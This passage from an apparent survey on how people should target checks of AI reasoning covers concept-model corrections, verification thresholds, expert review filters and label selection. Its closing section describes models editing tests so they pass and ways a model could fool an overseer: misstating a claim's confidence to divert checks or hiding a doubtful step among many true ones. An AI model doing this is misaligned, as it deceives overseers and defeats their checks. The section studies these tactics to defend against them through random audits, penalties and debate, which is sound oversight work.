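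Letting participants change the concepts had no measurable benefit. They changed 22% of the values that disagreed with the dataset's labels and 9% of those that agreed, so they were better than chance at finding mistakes but missed most of them. At these rates, most of their changes replaced a right value with a wrong one unless the model had more than 29% of the concepts wrong. Their accuracy was 82% on emails where they changed something and 83% where they did not. Some of the apparent mistakes in concept values may be reasonable disagreements, since people can differ over whether an email creates time pressure.

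The sparrow study gave participants a less familiar task and clearer concepts. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand, which avoided the problems with the usual bird labels. This time people changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed at least one concept and 79% of those where they changed none.

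Participants were significantly more accurate when they could see the concepts, whether or not they could change them, than when they had no support. The predicted answer alone did not significantly improve accuracy. Much of the benefit came from photographs that the model had classified correctly. On those, people were right 74% of the time without support, 85% with the predicted answer, 90% when they could also see the concepts and 89% when they could change them. On photographs that the model got wrong, participants who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time, compared with roughly 69% for people without support, a figure implied by the reported averages. The model may therefore have misled some participants even when they could correct it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

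About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows). Leaving them out raises accuracy on the sparrows from 83% to 86%, which is significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the predicted answer (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues take this as evidence that active interaction helps. They acknowledge that the remaining participants may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains everything, because the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. The objection is stronger than they allow, because the group that saw only the predicted answer also included some unmotivated people, and nobody could identify and remove them. The fair comparison is between the full groups, whose accuracies of 83% and 79% did not differ significantly.

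Interaction also affected what people thought of the model. In both studies, participants who had changed concepts rated the model's ability to outperform a novice lower than participants who saw only the predicted answer, although overall trust did not differ. Someone who finds a wrong concept learns about the model as well as the item, and may doubt the model on the next item too.

These rates are not the error rates of a deliberate check, because a participant may have left a wrong value unchanged without looking at it. If the participants who never changed anything saw typical items, the others must have changed about half of the wrong sparrow concepts and 8% of the right ones. An engineer who caught half of false claims and rejected 8% of true ones would gain 0.14 from checking A, about a third of the value of a perfect check.

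Neither study tested an intervention policy. Participants chose which checks to make and how many, and they saw no probabilities, so they could not have followed even a simple rule such as "most uncertain first". The results show that people can find some of a model's mistakes when the concepts are clear, but not whether telling people where to look would help them find more.

### Correctors who are right 80% of the time

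Skirzyński and colleagues did combine a policy with imperfect corrections, although a computer simulated the expert. They used their fictional robots and the responsiveness rule, which picks the concepts most likely to change the predicted answer. One of three correctors then supplied the values of those concepts. The first was always right. The second, the simulated expert, was right 80% of the time on every concept. The third, a small and now dated language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was right about 80% of the time overall and saw a sharper image of each robot than the concept model did.

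The comparison used two rules for assigning robots to types. One made the two types equally common, and the other put 87.5% of robots in one type to imitate tasks such as diagnosing a rare disease. The table shows the percentage of robots that the model classified correctly. "All" means the corrector gave a value for every concept of each robot the policy selected.

| Robots | Corrector | No corrections | At most one | At most three | All |
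|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types equally common | Perfect | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Types equally common | Simulated expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Types equally common | Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| One type rare | Perfect | 83.9 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| One type rare | Simulated expert | 83.9 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| One type rare | Language model | 83.9 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 87.5 |

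The gains in the lower half look larger than they are. Always naming the common type would score 87.5%. The uncorrected model scored below that, the language model's corrections only raised it to that level, and the expert's corrections raised it at most three points higher. These results also come from four training runs, compared with ten for the upper half.

With perfect corrections, a larger budget never did noticeable harm. With the expert, a second and third correction lowered accuracy by 2.0 points when the types were equally common and by 0.8 when one was rare, probably because the expert overwrote values that were already good. The model could only guess whether a robot had knees, so an expert who is right 80% of the time improves on it, but she introduces more errors than she removes on a concept that the model detects correctly 95% of the time.

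Overwriting also discards the model's own evidence. Suppose the model gives a concept a probability of 0.9 and the expert reports that it is absent. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.69, so the concept is still probably present, but a standard correction sets the probability to 0. The responsiveness score also ignores the expert's mistakes, because it treats the model's probability that a concept is present as the probability that the expert will say so.

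The expert and the language model were about equally accurate on average, but the expert's corrections were much more useful. Averaged over this set of concepts and a less complete one, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model 11%. Nearly all of the difference came from the knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The language model was right about them 50% of the time, no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced only the language model's answers about knees with the expert's, accuracy after at most one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. Replacing the expert's answers about knees with the language model's lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 84.0%.

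An overseer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful her checks will be, because their usefulness depends on her accuracy on the claims that the policy selects. These claims are often hard for the model. If they are hard for her for the same reason, such as a blurred image, a policy that looks good when tested with dataset labels may select the claims she is worst at checking.

### When a correct correction does harm

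Even a perfect corrector can make an answer worse. One cause is *information leakage*, in which the values that a concept model passes to its last stage carry information about the image beyond the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces this to training, which rewards each value for predicting its concept but doesn't stop the value from encoding other information. In the extreme case, one value could encode the entire image and still meet the training objective.

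Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays gives "enlarged heart" a value of about 0.95 when there is also fluid around the lungs and about 0.75 when there is not. Both values mean that the heart is enlarged, but the model's last stage can learn to use the difference as a sign of fluid. If a radiologist correctly confirms an enlarged heart on an X-ray with a value of 0.75, her confirmation sets the value to 1. The last stage then responds as though there were fluid, which may make the diagnosis wrong.

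Many concept models pass on a score with no upper or lower limit instead of a probability, which creates another difficulty. Certainty would require an infinite score, so a correction usually sets the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". Every heart that the radiologist confirms as enlarged then gets the same high score, whatever else the image shows.

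Skirzyński and colleagues separated the harm done by leakage from the effect of the corrected value. They trained models on concept labels that software had produced by matching images with words. For one such model, at most one perfect correction per robot lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 60.8%, and correcting every concept lowered it to 53.6%. They then repeated the corrections using the model's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. These added no new information, yet accuracy fell by 11.3 points on average, compared with 14.7 points for the true values. For another model, whose concepts a language model had chosen, both kinds of correction lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Most of the loss came from replacing the values, whether or not the replacements were right.

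A standard model trained on the true concept labels passed the same test. Using its own rounded predictions left its accuracy unchanged, and using the true values raised accuracy by 25.4 points on the robots the policy had selected. The test needs no human checks, so developers could run it before they ask people to correct a model.

The harm also appears on real images. On skin lesions, correcting concepts labelled by clinicians raised accuracy, as described earlier. When the concepts were labelled automatically, supplying up to two correct values per image lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%. On 25 bird species, a model with automatic labels started at 84.8% accuracy, far above the one with human labels. Correcting up to ten concepts made little difference, but correcting every concept lowered accuracy to 44.5%. The bird figures come from a single training run.

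*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a remedy that works during training. It adds a penalty on

I(*Z<sub>j</sub>*; *X* | *C<sub>j</sub>*),

the information that the score *Z<sub>j</sub>* gives about the image *X* to someone who already knows the concept *C<sub>j</sub>*. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A correction can then use the same two values, so the last stage receives an input like those it saw in training.

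Removing leakage can lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the leaked information may be all the model has to work with. Correcting the listed concepts cannot replace a missing one. In one version of the robot task, the concepts described six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had a type that was not listed. After perfect corrections to every listed concept, the model correctly classified 77% of the robots with unlisted foot types, compared with 92% of the others. An overseer who finds that every listed claim is true may still need to ask what the list omits.

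### One large check or many small ones

An overseer can also spend her time on a single check of the whole answer instead of several checks of its parts. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the protocol for reviewing a conference schedule, worked out when each approach is better if the person makes mistakes. Let *c* be the chance that she carries out a check correctly, and *q* the chance that a false answer passes a correctly executed check. A false answer then passes with probability at most

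1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If she makes *n* such checks and accepts only when all of them pass, her chance of accepting a false answer is at most this number to the power *n*. She accepts a true answer with probability at least (*ac*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *a* is the chance that the model supplies the details she needs. Each additional check therefore protects her against false answers but gives her another chance to reject a true one. If the engineer wrongly rejects 5% of true steps and throws out a derivation at the first rejection, she has only a 13% chance of accepting a flawless forty-step derivation.

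Zhang and colleagues then let *c* depend on the person's effort:

*c* = *f*(*e*, *ξ*) exp(−*ℓ*/*r*(*ξ*)).

Here *e* is the effort she spends on the check, *ξ* is her expertise, and *ℓ* is the load, or how much she has to read and keep in mind. Both *f* and *r* rise with expertise, and *f* also rises with effort. With a fixed budget, splitting the review gives each check less effort, which lowers *c*. Splitting can still help if each small check is much less demanding than the large one.

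In one example, a model claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices, **A** and **B**, and gives the result **C**. The reviewer can redo the whole multiplication and compare. Or she can pick a random list of zeros and ones, *t*, and check whether **A**(**B***t*) equals **C***t*, which takes far less arithmetic. If **C** is wrong and she makes no mistakes, each check misses the error at most half the time, so five checks all miss it at most about 3% of the time. The targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. Both reviews have the same total effort and the same calculating tool.

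| Review | Chance of accepting a wrong product, at most | Chance of accepting a right product, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets. Four would let too many wrong products through, and six would reject too many right ones.

The result depends on numbers that Zhang and colleagues assumed. When they halved the load of the full multiplication, its chance of accepting a wrong product fell to at most 3.4% and its chance of accepting a right one rose to at least 96.6%, so it met both targets too. The 6.2% is also a worst case, in which every slip lets a wrong product through. In practice, a reviewer who makes an arithmetic mistake would rarely get the same wrong matrix as the model. The example shows how small checks could work better than the full multiplication, but it doesn't show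 how often they do, because no people took part.

Small checks work well here because each one has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the matrix. Checking one item from a long list is much less likely to expose an error. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who gets 90% of checks right, Zhang and colleagues calculate that she would need 332 random checks to keep false acceptances below 5%. With that many checks, she would almost certainly reject a correct schedule by mistake. For a derivation with forty steps and one mistake, the same formula gives 132 checks, more than three times the number of steps. She would do better to check every step once, or to use a policy that selects the steps likely to be wrong.

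Splitting a review can also remove context that a checker needs. This may have happened to Ought's judges, who each saw only one step. The formula can account for the lost context as a higher load on a judge who has to reconstruct it, but nobody has measured that load for written reasoning.

In an earlier study, Cai and colleagues had people correct GPT-3's reasoning, and used ideas from economics to weigh the cost of that work against the benefit of better answers. Their model helps decide how much correction to pay for, but not which step to correct. Going by their arithmetic results, people had to review eight or nine problems for each additional right answer.

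## Spreading checks over many answers

An engineer who reviews one calculation has to choose which steps to check. If she reviews a whole day's calculations, she also has to decide how much time to spend on each. Giving every answer the same number of checks wastes effort, because another check is usually worth less on a safe answer than on a doubtful one.

### Dividing a budget between two answers

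Suppose a model has calculated the loads for a road bridge and a footbridge. Each answer is right only if three independent claims all hold. The road bridge's claims have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, and the footbridge's have 0.99 each. The engineer again gains 1 for accepting a right answer, loses 4 for accepting a wrong one and gets 0 for rejecting.

She would accept both answers unchecked, so a perfect check helps only if it finds a false claim and saves her the loss of 4. If earlier checks on the same answer have passed, checking a claim that is true with probability *p* is worth 4(1 − *p*). The checks are therefore worth 0.40, 0.20 and 0.08 for the three claims about the road bridge, and 0.04 for each claim about the footbridge.

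If she has time for two checks and spends one on each bridge, she gains 0.44. Checking the road bridge's most doubtful claim and then, if it passes, the next most doubtful one gains her 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.58. In the 10% of cases where the first check fails, she rejects the road bridge and uses her other check on the footbridge, which adds 0.004. The equal split therefore loses about a quarter of the possible gain.

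To get a general rule, let *V<sub>j</sub>*(*b<sub>j</sub>*) be the expected value of her decision on answer *j* after she spends *b<sub>j</sub>* minutes checking it. She wants the largest total Σ *V<sub>j</sub>*(*b<sub>j</sub>*) for which the minutes add up to her budget. If her last minute on the footbridge gained less than one more minute on the road bridge would, moving that minute would raise the total. At the best split no such move helps, so

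*V<sub>j</sub>*′(*b<sub>j</sub>*) = λ

for every answer that gets any time. In words, the last minute on each answer has the same value, λ. An answer whose first minute is worth less than λ gets none. Real checks take more than a minute, so the values match only roughly, and in practice she works through the checks in order of value per minute.

λ also tells her when to stop. Suppose each check takes 20 minutes for the road bridge and 5 for the footbridge. The road bridge's checks are then worth 0.020, 0.010 and 0.004 per minute, and the footbridge's 0.008. She should check two claims about the road bridge, then all three about the footbridge, and only then the last one about the road bridge. If other work is worth 0.005 per minute to her, she should skip that last check. λ does the same job as the price per check in active feature acquisition.

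The rule assumes that each check on an answer is worth less than the one before. This assumption fails for the bridge with two possible grades of steel, where one check is worth 0.175 and two in the right order are worth 0.70. Suppose the engineer has two checks to divide between that bridge and the one in the original worked example. If she always makes the most valuable next check, she checks claim A and then one of the steel calculations, for a total expected value of 0.9625. Using both checks on the steel bridge would give her 1.0875. When checks are useful only together, she has to compare whole plans for using them.

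### Calling the person only for middling scores

A company whose model produces thousands of answers a day can't have a person check each one. It can run a cheap automatic check on every answer and call a person only when the result is unclear. In their ICML paper *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call the cheap check "weak verification" and the trusted one "strong verification". The weak check gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1. A policy then uses this score to accept the answer, reject it or call the strong checker. Dip and colleagues' learned policies also chose which answers to verify, but used features of the attempt instead of a verifier's score.

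The engineer's payoffs show where the limits should lie. Suppose that *w* is a calibrated probability and that a full review takes time worth *k* and never makes a mistake. Accepting is worth 5*w* − 4, rejecting is worth 0, and a review is worth *w* − *k*, because she then accepts an answer only if it is right. A review beats rejecting when *w* is above *k*, and it beats accepting when *w* is below 1 − *k*/4. With *k* = 0.2, she should review answers that score between 0.20 and 0.95. This range narrows as her time becomes more valuable, and it disappears when *k* reaches 0.8.

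Kiyani and colleagues prove that a rule with two thresholds is optimal whenever the weak score is calibrated. Real scores often are not, and the mix of questions can change over time. Their algorithm therefore adjusts both thresholds as it goes, to keep two error rates near limits that the user sets:

- The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the policy accepts without a strong check. Its limit is α.
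- The *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that the policy rejects without a strong check. Its limit is β.

Each time the strong checker finds a wrong answer, the acceptance threshold τ moves by

η(1[*w* > τ] − α) / *q*.

Here η is a step size, *q* is the probability that the policy called the strong checker on that answer, and 1[*w* > τ] is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold rises if the policy would have accepted the wrong answer and falls slightly if it would not have. The rises and falls balance when the policy would accept a share α of wrong answers. The same kind of rule adjusts the rejection threshold, using right answers and β instead of wrong answers and α.

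The policy also has to send the strong checker a random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject. Without these audits, a policy could accept nearly everything and have no measure of how many of those answers were wrong. Dividing by *q* gives each audit more weight when audits are rare. With η = 0.05, α = 0.15 and audits of 10% of such answers, one wrong answer found in an audit raises the threshold by 0.425, almost half the scale. Auditing fewer answers saves time but makes the thresholds fluctuate more.

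The guarantee needs no assumptions about the questions, the model or the weak score. With probability at least 1 − δ, after *N* wrong answers the false acceptance rate exceeds α by no more than

(1 + 2η/*q*) / (η*N*) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ) / (3*Nq*),

where *q* is now the lowest audit probability. The same formula covers false rejections, with *N* counting right answers. With the settings above and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.35 after 1,000 wrong answers and 0.03 after 100,000. A user who asks for at most 15% false acceptances is therefore guaranteed only about 50% after 1,000 wrong answers. That may be enough for a large online service, but it offers one engineer very little. The rate is also an average over all questions, so the policy could accept most wrong answers on one topic and still stay within the limit.

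No person did any checking in the experiments. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, a second language model scored each move, and a program with access to the solution acted as the strong checker.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both error limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
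| Both error limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

The first 1.24 strong checks per puzzle added 5.4 points, and the last 2.45 added only 1.1. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where GPT-4o compared each answer with the known one. The policy solved 60% of these problems with 2 strong checks each, while checking everything solved 63.5% with 2.8. The weak scores were less decisive on these problems, where GPT-4o-mini made the most mistakes and got about half the problems wrong.

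### Several cheap checkers

One cheap checker may suit easy questions and another hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, a paper from October, extend the method to a pool of weak verifiers. For each answer, their algorithm, OMVV, picks one verifier at random, with probabilities that favour those with low past losses. The loss of verifier *k* on an answer is

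θ(*s<sub>k</sub>* − *g*)² + (1 − θ)*c<sub>k</sub>*,

where *s<sub>k</sub>* is its score, *g* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *c<sub>k</sub>* is the verifier's cost, and θ sets the balance between accuracy and cost. Each verifier has its own two thresholds. Its score also takes account of how many of the model's other attempts at the same question gave the same answer.

They prove a similar guarantee on the two error rates. They also prove that the average loss approaches that of the best single verifier, even though nobody knows in advance which one that is. The experiments used two small language models as weak verifiers, at 0.1 and 0.2 of the cost of a strong check. GPT-4o or a grading program made the strong checks. Both error limits were 20%. These are the results on 400 problems from MATH:

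| Method | Problems solved | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller verifier alone | 67.8% | 76.6% | 8.5% | 0.371 |
| Larger verifier alone | 69.8% | 58.5% | 8.1% | 0.343 |
| OMVV | 73.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 0.308 |

With a single verifier, the method of Kiyani and colleagues exceeded the limit on false acceptances on all four datasets in the main comparison. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the MATH run, with five attempts at each problem, contained at most 2,000 answers, too few for a tight guarantee. OMVV met both limits on every dataset.

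It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing between verifiers. On MATH, both weak verifiers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so agreement between attempts may account for much of the improvement. The evidence for lower cost is weaker than the evidence for better accuracy, because the cost figures are inconsistent. Hajihashemi and Shen report that OMVV picked the smaller verifier with a probability of 0.551 on easy MATH problems and 0.190 on hard ones. At those rates, the weak checks alone would cost at least 0.145 per answer and the total would be at least 0.340, about the same as for the larger verifier alone.

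### Saving experts' time without losing discoveries

If accepting a wrong answer would be disastrous, no answer should be accepted without a person checking it. With a loss of *L* instead of 4, the engineer's upper threshold becomes 1 − *k*/*L*, which approaches 1 as *L* grows. An automatic check can then only reject answers or pass them on to her. This arrangement suits research mathematics, where correct solutions are rare and rejecting one may lose a discovery.

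Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, another October paper, study this case. Their verifier should reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small share of right ones. Suppose a share *p* of solutions is right, and the verifier rejects a share *r* of wrong solutions and a share *f* of right ones. For every right solution that reaches an expert, the expert reviews an average of

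1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

solutions. If 5% of solutions are right and nothing filters them, that is 20 reviews. A filter that rejects 5% of right solutions and 38.4% of wrong ones reduces it to 13.3. If the filter rejects 70.4% of wrong ones, it falls to 6.9.

The OSVerify method relies on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. A language model splits the solution into two parts, splits each part again, and looks for errors in the whole and in every part. A validator then receives the full solution with one proposed error at a time and judges 16 times whether that error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "yes" verdicts for any one error passes a threshold.

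Nie and colleagues compared this with a vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution. They used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions each method rejected when limited to rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

| Benchmark | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
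| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions sent to experts by 46% without training and by 57% with the trained validator. Averaged the same way, the reduction for a second model, gpt-5-mini, was about 35% without training. Nie and colleagues calculated these reductions from solutions with known labels and did not measure experts' time. They also used the test solutions to choose every threshold, for both voting and OSVerify, so a threshold set in advance might let through more wrong solutions or reject too many right ones.

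They used stronger models for real research. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they gave it, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after corrections. An overseer who rejected every paper with a confirmed error would have lost 11 sound results, so a confirmed error should sometimes lead to a repair instead of a rejection. OSVerify also served as the filter for an automated problem solver that proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, an area of number theory and geometry, and experts then confirmed the proofs.

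### Limits on screening many claims and inspecting few

Cheap screening can improve the choice of what to inspect only so far. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit for an overseer who screens *K* claims and inspects at most *B* of them. A share *p* of the claims is informative, meaning that inspecting one gives *I* bits of information on average. Inspecting the rest gives nothing. The screening score of each claim carries *J* bits about whether the claim is informative. The total information gained is then at most

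*B I* (*p* + √(ln 2 / 2) √(*JK*/*B*)).

The first term in the brackets is the hit rate for inspecting claims at random, and the second is the most that screening can add to it.

Suppose the overseer screens 1,000 claims and inspects 10, that 10% of all claims are informative, and that *J* is 0.01 bits. Random choice would find one informative claim on average. The limit is a fraction of 0.1 + 0.589, or about 6.9 of the 10 inspected claims. Because of the square root, doubling the contribution of screening takes at least four times as many claims, and the total can't exceed the 10 claims inspected.

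One simple policy inspects the claims with the highest scores. When scores are only weakly informative and the share of claims inspected stays fixed, this policy's gain grows with *J* at the same rate as the limit. How close the gain comes to the limit depends on the distribution of the scores. If they follow a normal distribution, the policy would find about two informative claims in the example, far fewer than 6.9. Screening 10,000 claims instead of 1,000 would then increase the contribution of screening by about 26%. If a few claims stand out by a wide margin, as in a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with exponent 4, the same increase in claims screened would more than double that contribution.

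An overseer can test which case applies by doubling the number of claims screened. If the best few candidates do not improve noticeably, more screening is unlikely to help. The theory assumes that claims are independent and that every inspection uses the same amount of the budget, and it is presented without experiments on real reviewers. According to You, publishing the result of an inspection also lets other people use it, which makes the same budget go further.

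### Checks that pay off in later answers

A check can have value beyond the answer it belongs to, for example if its result helps to train an automatic checker. If the result affects *N* later answers and improves the decision on each by *v* on average, the check is worth

its value for this answer + *Nv*.

In the engineer's original example, checking claim A was worth 0.40 and checking claim B was worth nothing. Suppose A's load formula is peculiar to this bridge, while the model uses B's kind of argument about steel strength all the time and the automatic checker cannot distinguish good versions from bad ones. If training the checker on a label for B would improve each later decision by 0.01, that label is worth more than a check on A once it affects more than 40 answers. Checking A is still the better choice for deciding about this bridge.

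In an extreme case from 2023, Lightman and colleagues favoured *convincing wrong solutions* when they collected step labels from people. Their best process reward model rated these solutions highly although the final answer was wrong. The wrong answer was already enough to reject each solution, so the labels had no immediate value. They were useful for training because the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each solution.

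Human labels were too expensive for a direct test of this strategy, so they simulated one in which a large reward model labelled data for small ones:

1. They trained a small reward model, the selector, on one solution to each problem.
2. The selector scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
3. They chose a number of solutions for each problem. The most convincing wrong solutions made up 80%, and the most convincing of the remaining solutions, right or wrong, made up 20%.
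4. The large model scored the chosen solutions, and they trained a new small model on those scores.

This was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random, as estimated by comparing the slopes of lines fitted to the results. The largest training set, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend. Lightman and colleagues suspect that it had too little variety because it included a fifth of the available solutions.

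They also tried retraining the selector between rounds on all the data labelled so far. Training became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the resulting models were no better. They had retrained their reward model several times while collecting the human labels, but had no evidence that this retraining helped.

The recipe only works for problems with known answers. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by using the reward model's own uncertainty to choose which solutions to label. The model has several output layers, each of which estimates the probability that a step is correct. The method selects a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average probability lies between 0.05 and 0.95 or the layers disagree by more than a small amount. A language model, QwQ-32B,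 supplied the labels.

On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method used half the labels and matched the result of training on all of them, an F1 score of 0.673 out of 1 on a benchmark for finding the first wrong step. Choosing the same number of solutions at random scored 0.033 lower. On a larger pool of about 1.06 million solutions, the method skipped 47% of the labels. Duan and colleagues picked the thresholds by comparing settings on the same benchmark, which may make the result look better than it is, though most of the other settings also beat random choice.

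Lightman and colleagues targeted steps that the checker confidently got wrong, while Duan and colleagues targeted steps that it was unsure about. If every output layer is confident that a false step is true, the uncertainty method never selects that step for labeling, so the checker's error remains. A developer who knows some final answers could use them to look for these cases.

### How closely to space step labels

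A developer could also train a checker without step labels, using only whether each final answer is right. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) explains why this works badly for early steps. Whether step 3 was sound affects step 4, but each later step obscures the effect, until the final answer gives almost no information about whether step 3 was sound.

Let Δ² measure how strongly an error changes the state of the argument immediately after it happens, and let κ be the largest share of that signal that survives each later step. To tell a good step from a bad one by a result *d* steps later, a learner needs at least

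*n* ≥ (1 − ε)² / (κ<sup>*d*</sup> Δ²)

examples, where ε is the acceptable total error. Turning this around gives the greatest distance at which *n* examples can be enough, called the *critical horizon*:

ln(*n*Δ² / (1 − ε)²) / ln(1/κ).

For a forty-step derivation with κ = 0.7, Δ² = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the horizon is 13.5 steps, so the final answers give too little information about the first 26 steps. A label on an intermediate result gives the learner a nearer point to work back from. If the signal fades at the same rate everywhere, evenly spaced labels give the most signal about the hardest step to judge. Here the developer needs at least three labels per derivation, at steps 10, 20 and 30, because two would leave a gap of 14 steps. With a million examples, the horizon is 33 steps and one label in the middle could be enough, but the developer would have to label a million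 steps instead of 3,000.

If the signal fades faster in some places than in others, the developer should put each label as far past the previous one as the horizon allows. Labels then cluster where the signal fades fastest. Running the model many times from the same step does not solve the problem, because the runs tend to repeat the same mistakes. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2, then 500 runs give about as much information as five independent ones.

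These formulas give minimum requirements, so a step within the horizon may still be impossible to judge if the label reveals too little about it. They also don't determine which step to check in a single derivation. Even spacing suits a developer who wants to learn about every step across thousands of solutions, but an engineer who has good reason to doubt a particular step in one derivation should check that step.

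### Reusing a correction

An overseer's correction can also help with later cases without retraining. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) added a memory to a concept bottleneck model in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* and called the result CB2M. When someone corrects the concepts for an image, CB2M stores the correction with the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent that image. If the list for a new image is within a set distance of a stored one, CB2M applies the same correction. The researchers chose the largest distance at which reused corrections did not lower accuracy on the training data.

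In the experiments, the corrections came from the dataset's labels. On altered versions of the bird photographs, the memory raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. On the photographs where it reused a correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. These figures imply that CB2M reused corrections on only about one photograph in twenty, but that the model had been wrong on nearly all of those.

Retraining the model did better than CB2M on the birds, reaching 74.7%, and on a task with coloured digits, where it scored 88.1% to CB2M's 74.9%. CB2M did better on digits with few examples of the number nine, scoring 94.0% to 91.8%. The memory can also flag new images that resemble past mistakes, so that a person can check those first.

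Reusing corrections also spreads any mistakes in them. If a person wrongly reports that a bird's wing is black, CB2M may repeat the error on every similar photograph. A correction that many later answers will share therefore deserves more care than one that affects a single answer. In the earlier example of an engineer who makes mistakes, a colleague's second check of claim A was worth 0.053. It would be worth 1.06 if twenty such answers depended on the same verdict.

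## When the model influences which claims get checked

Every score so far relies on the model's own probabilities and its division of the answer into claims. These may be inaccurate, but the calculations assume that nothing has shaped them to mislead the overseer. Training can break that assumption by rewarding answers that only look right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained to write software often learn to edit their tests so that the tests always pass.

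In the engineer's worked example, claim A, about the load formula, had a probability of 0.9. Suppose A is false but the model reports 0.99. Under "most uncertain first", she still checks claim B. Choosing by value of information now fails too, because checking A appears to be worth 0.04 and checking C 0.076, so she checks C, finds it true, accepts a wrong answer and loses 4. Good calibration on past answers gives her little protection, since a model could report accurate probabilities for nearly every claim and overstate only the few that matter.

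The way a model divides its argument into claims can also mislead the overseer. The model can put a doubtful assumption in the middle of a long step, or surround it with dozens of true steps that use up the limited number of checks she can make.

### Random audits

If the model can predict which steps the engineer will check, it can put the error somewhere else. She can prevent this by choosing steps at random after the model has committed to its answer. With *n* claims, one of them false, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is

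(*n* − 1)/*n* × (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *k* + 1) = (*n* − *k*)/*n*.

Random checks therefore find a single false claim with probability *k*/*n*, or 7.5% in the bridge example. Without further information, no other policy guarantees a higher probability. The overseer's chances of checking each claim add up to at most *k*, so at least one claim has a chance of *k*/*n* or less, and a model that can predict her policy can put the error there. Random checks work better when the answer depends on many false claims. If five of the forty steps are false, three checks find at least one of them 34% of the time.

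A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose a false claim raises the model's reward by *g* if nobody finds it and lowers it by *L* if somebody does. On average, including the claim changes the reward by

(1 − *k*/*n*)*g* − (*k*/*n*)*L*,

which is negative when *L* is greater than *g*(*n* − *k*)/*k*. For three checks on forty steps, the penalty must be more than 12.3 times the gain. If the engineer misses 30% of the false claims she checks, it must be 18 times the gain. If the model stretches the same argument to 400 steps, even a perfect checker needs a penalty of 132 times the gain.

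The penalty reduces the model's errors only if it is used in training. An engineer who rejects one answer from a finished model avoids a loss, but this does not improve the model's next answer.

Purely random checking also ignores any accurate information in the model's probabilities. As a compromise, the engineer could choose two checks by their value and the third at random. The engineer would then have at least a 2.5% chance of catching a single false step, wherever the model put it.

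### An opponent that picks the step

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposing sides and a person judges between them. Debate can work as an intervention policy. One model defends the bridge calculation, and the other reads all forty steps and labels one as wrong. The engineer checks only that step. The opponent wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise the defender wins. If the opponent can find the error, one check exposes it, whereas a single random check would find it 2.5% of the time.

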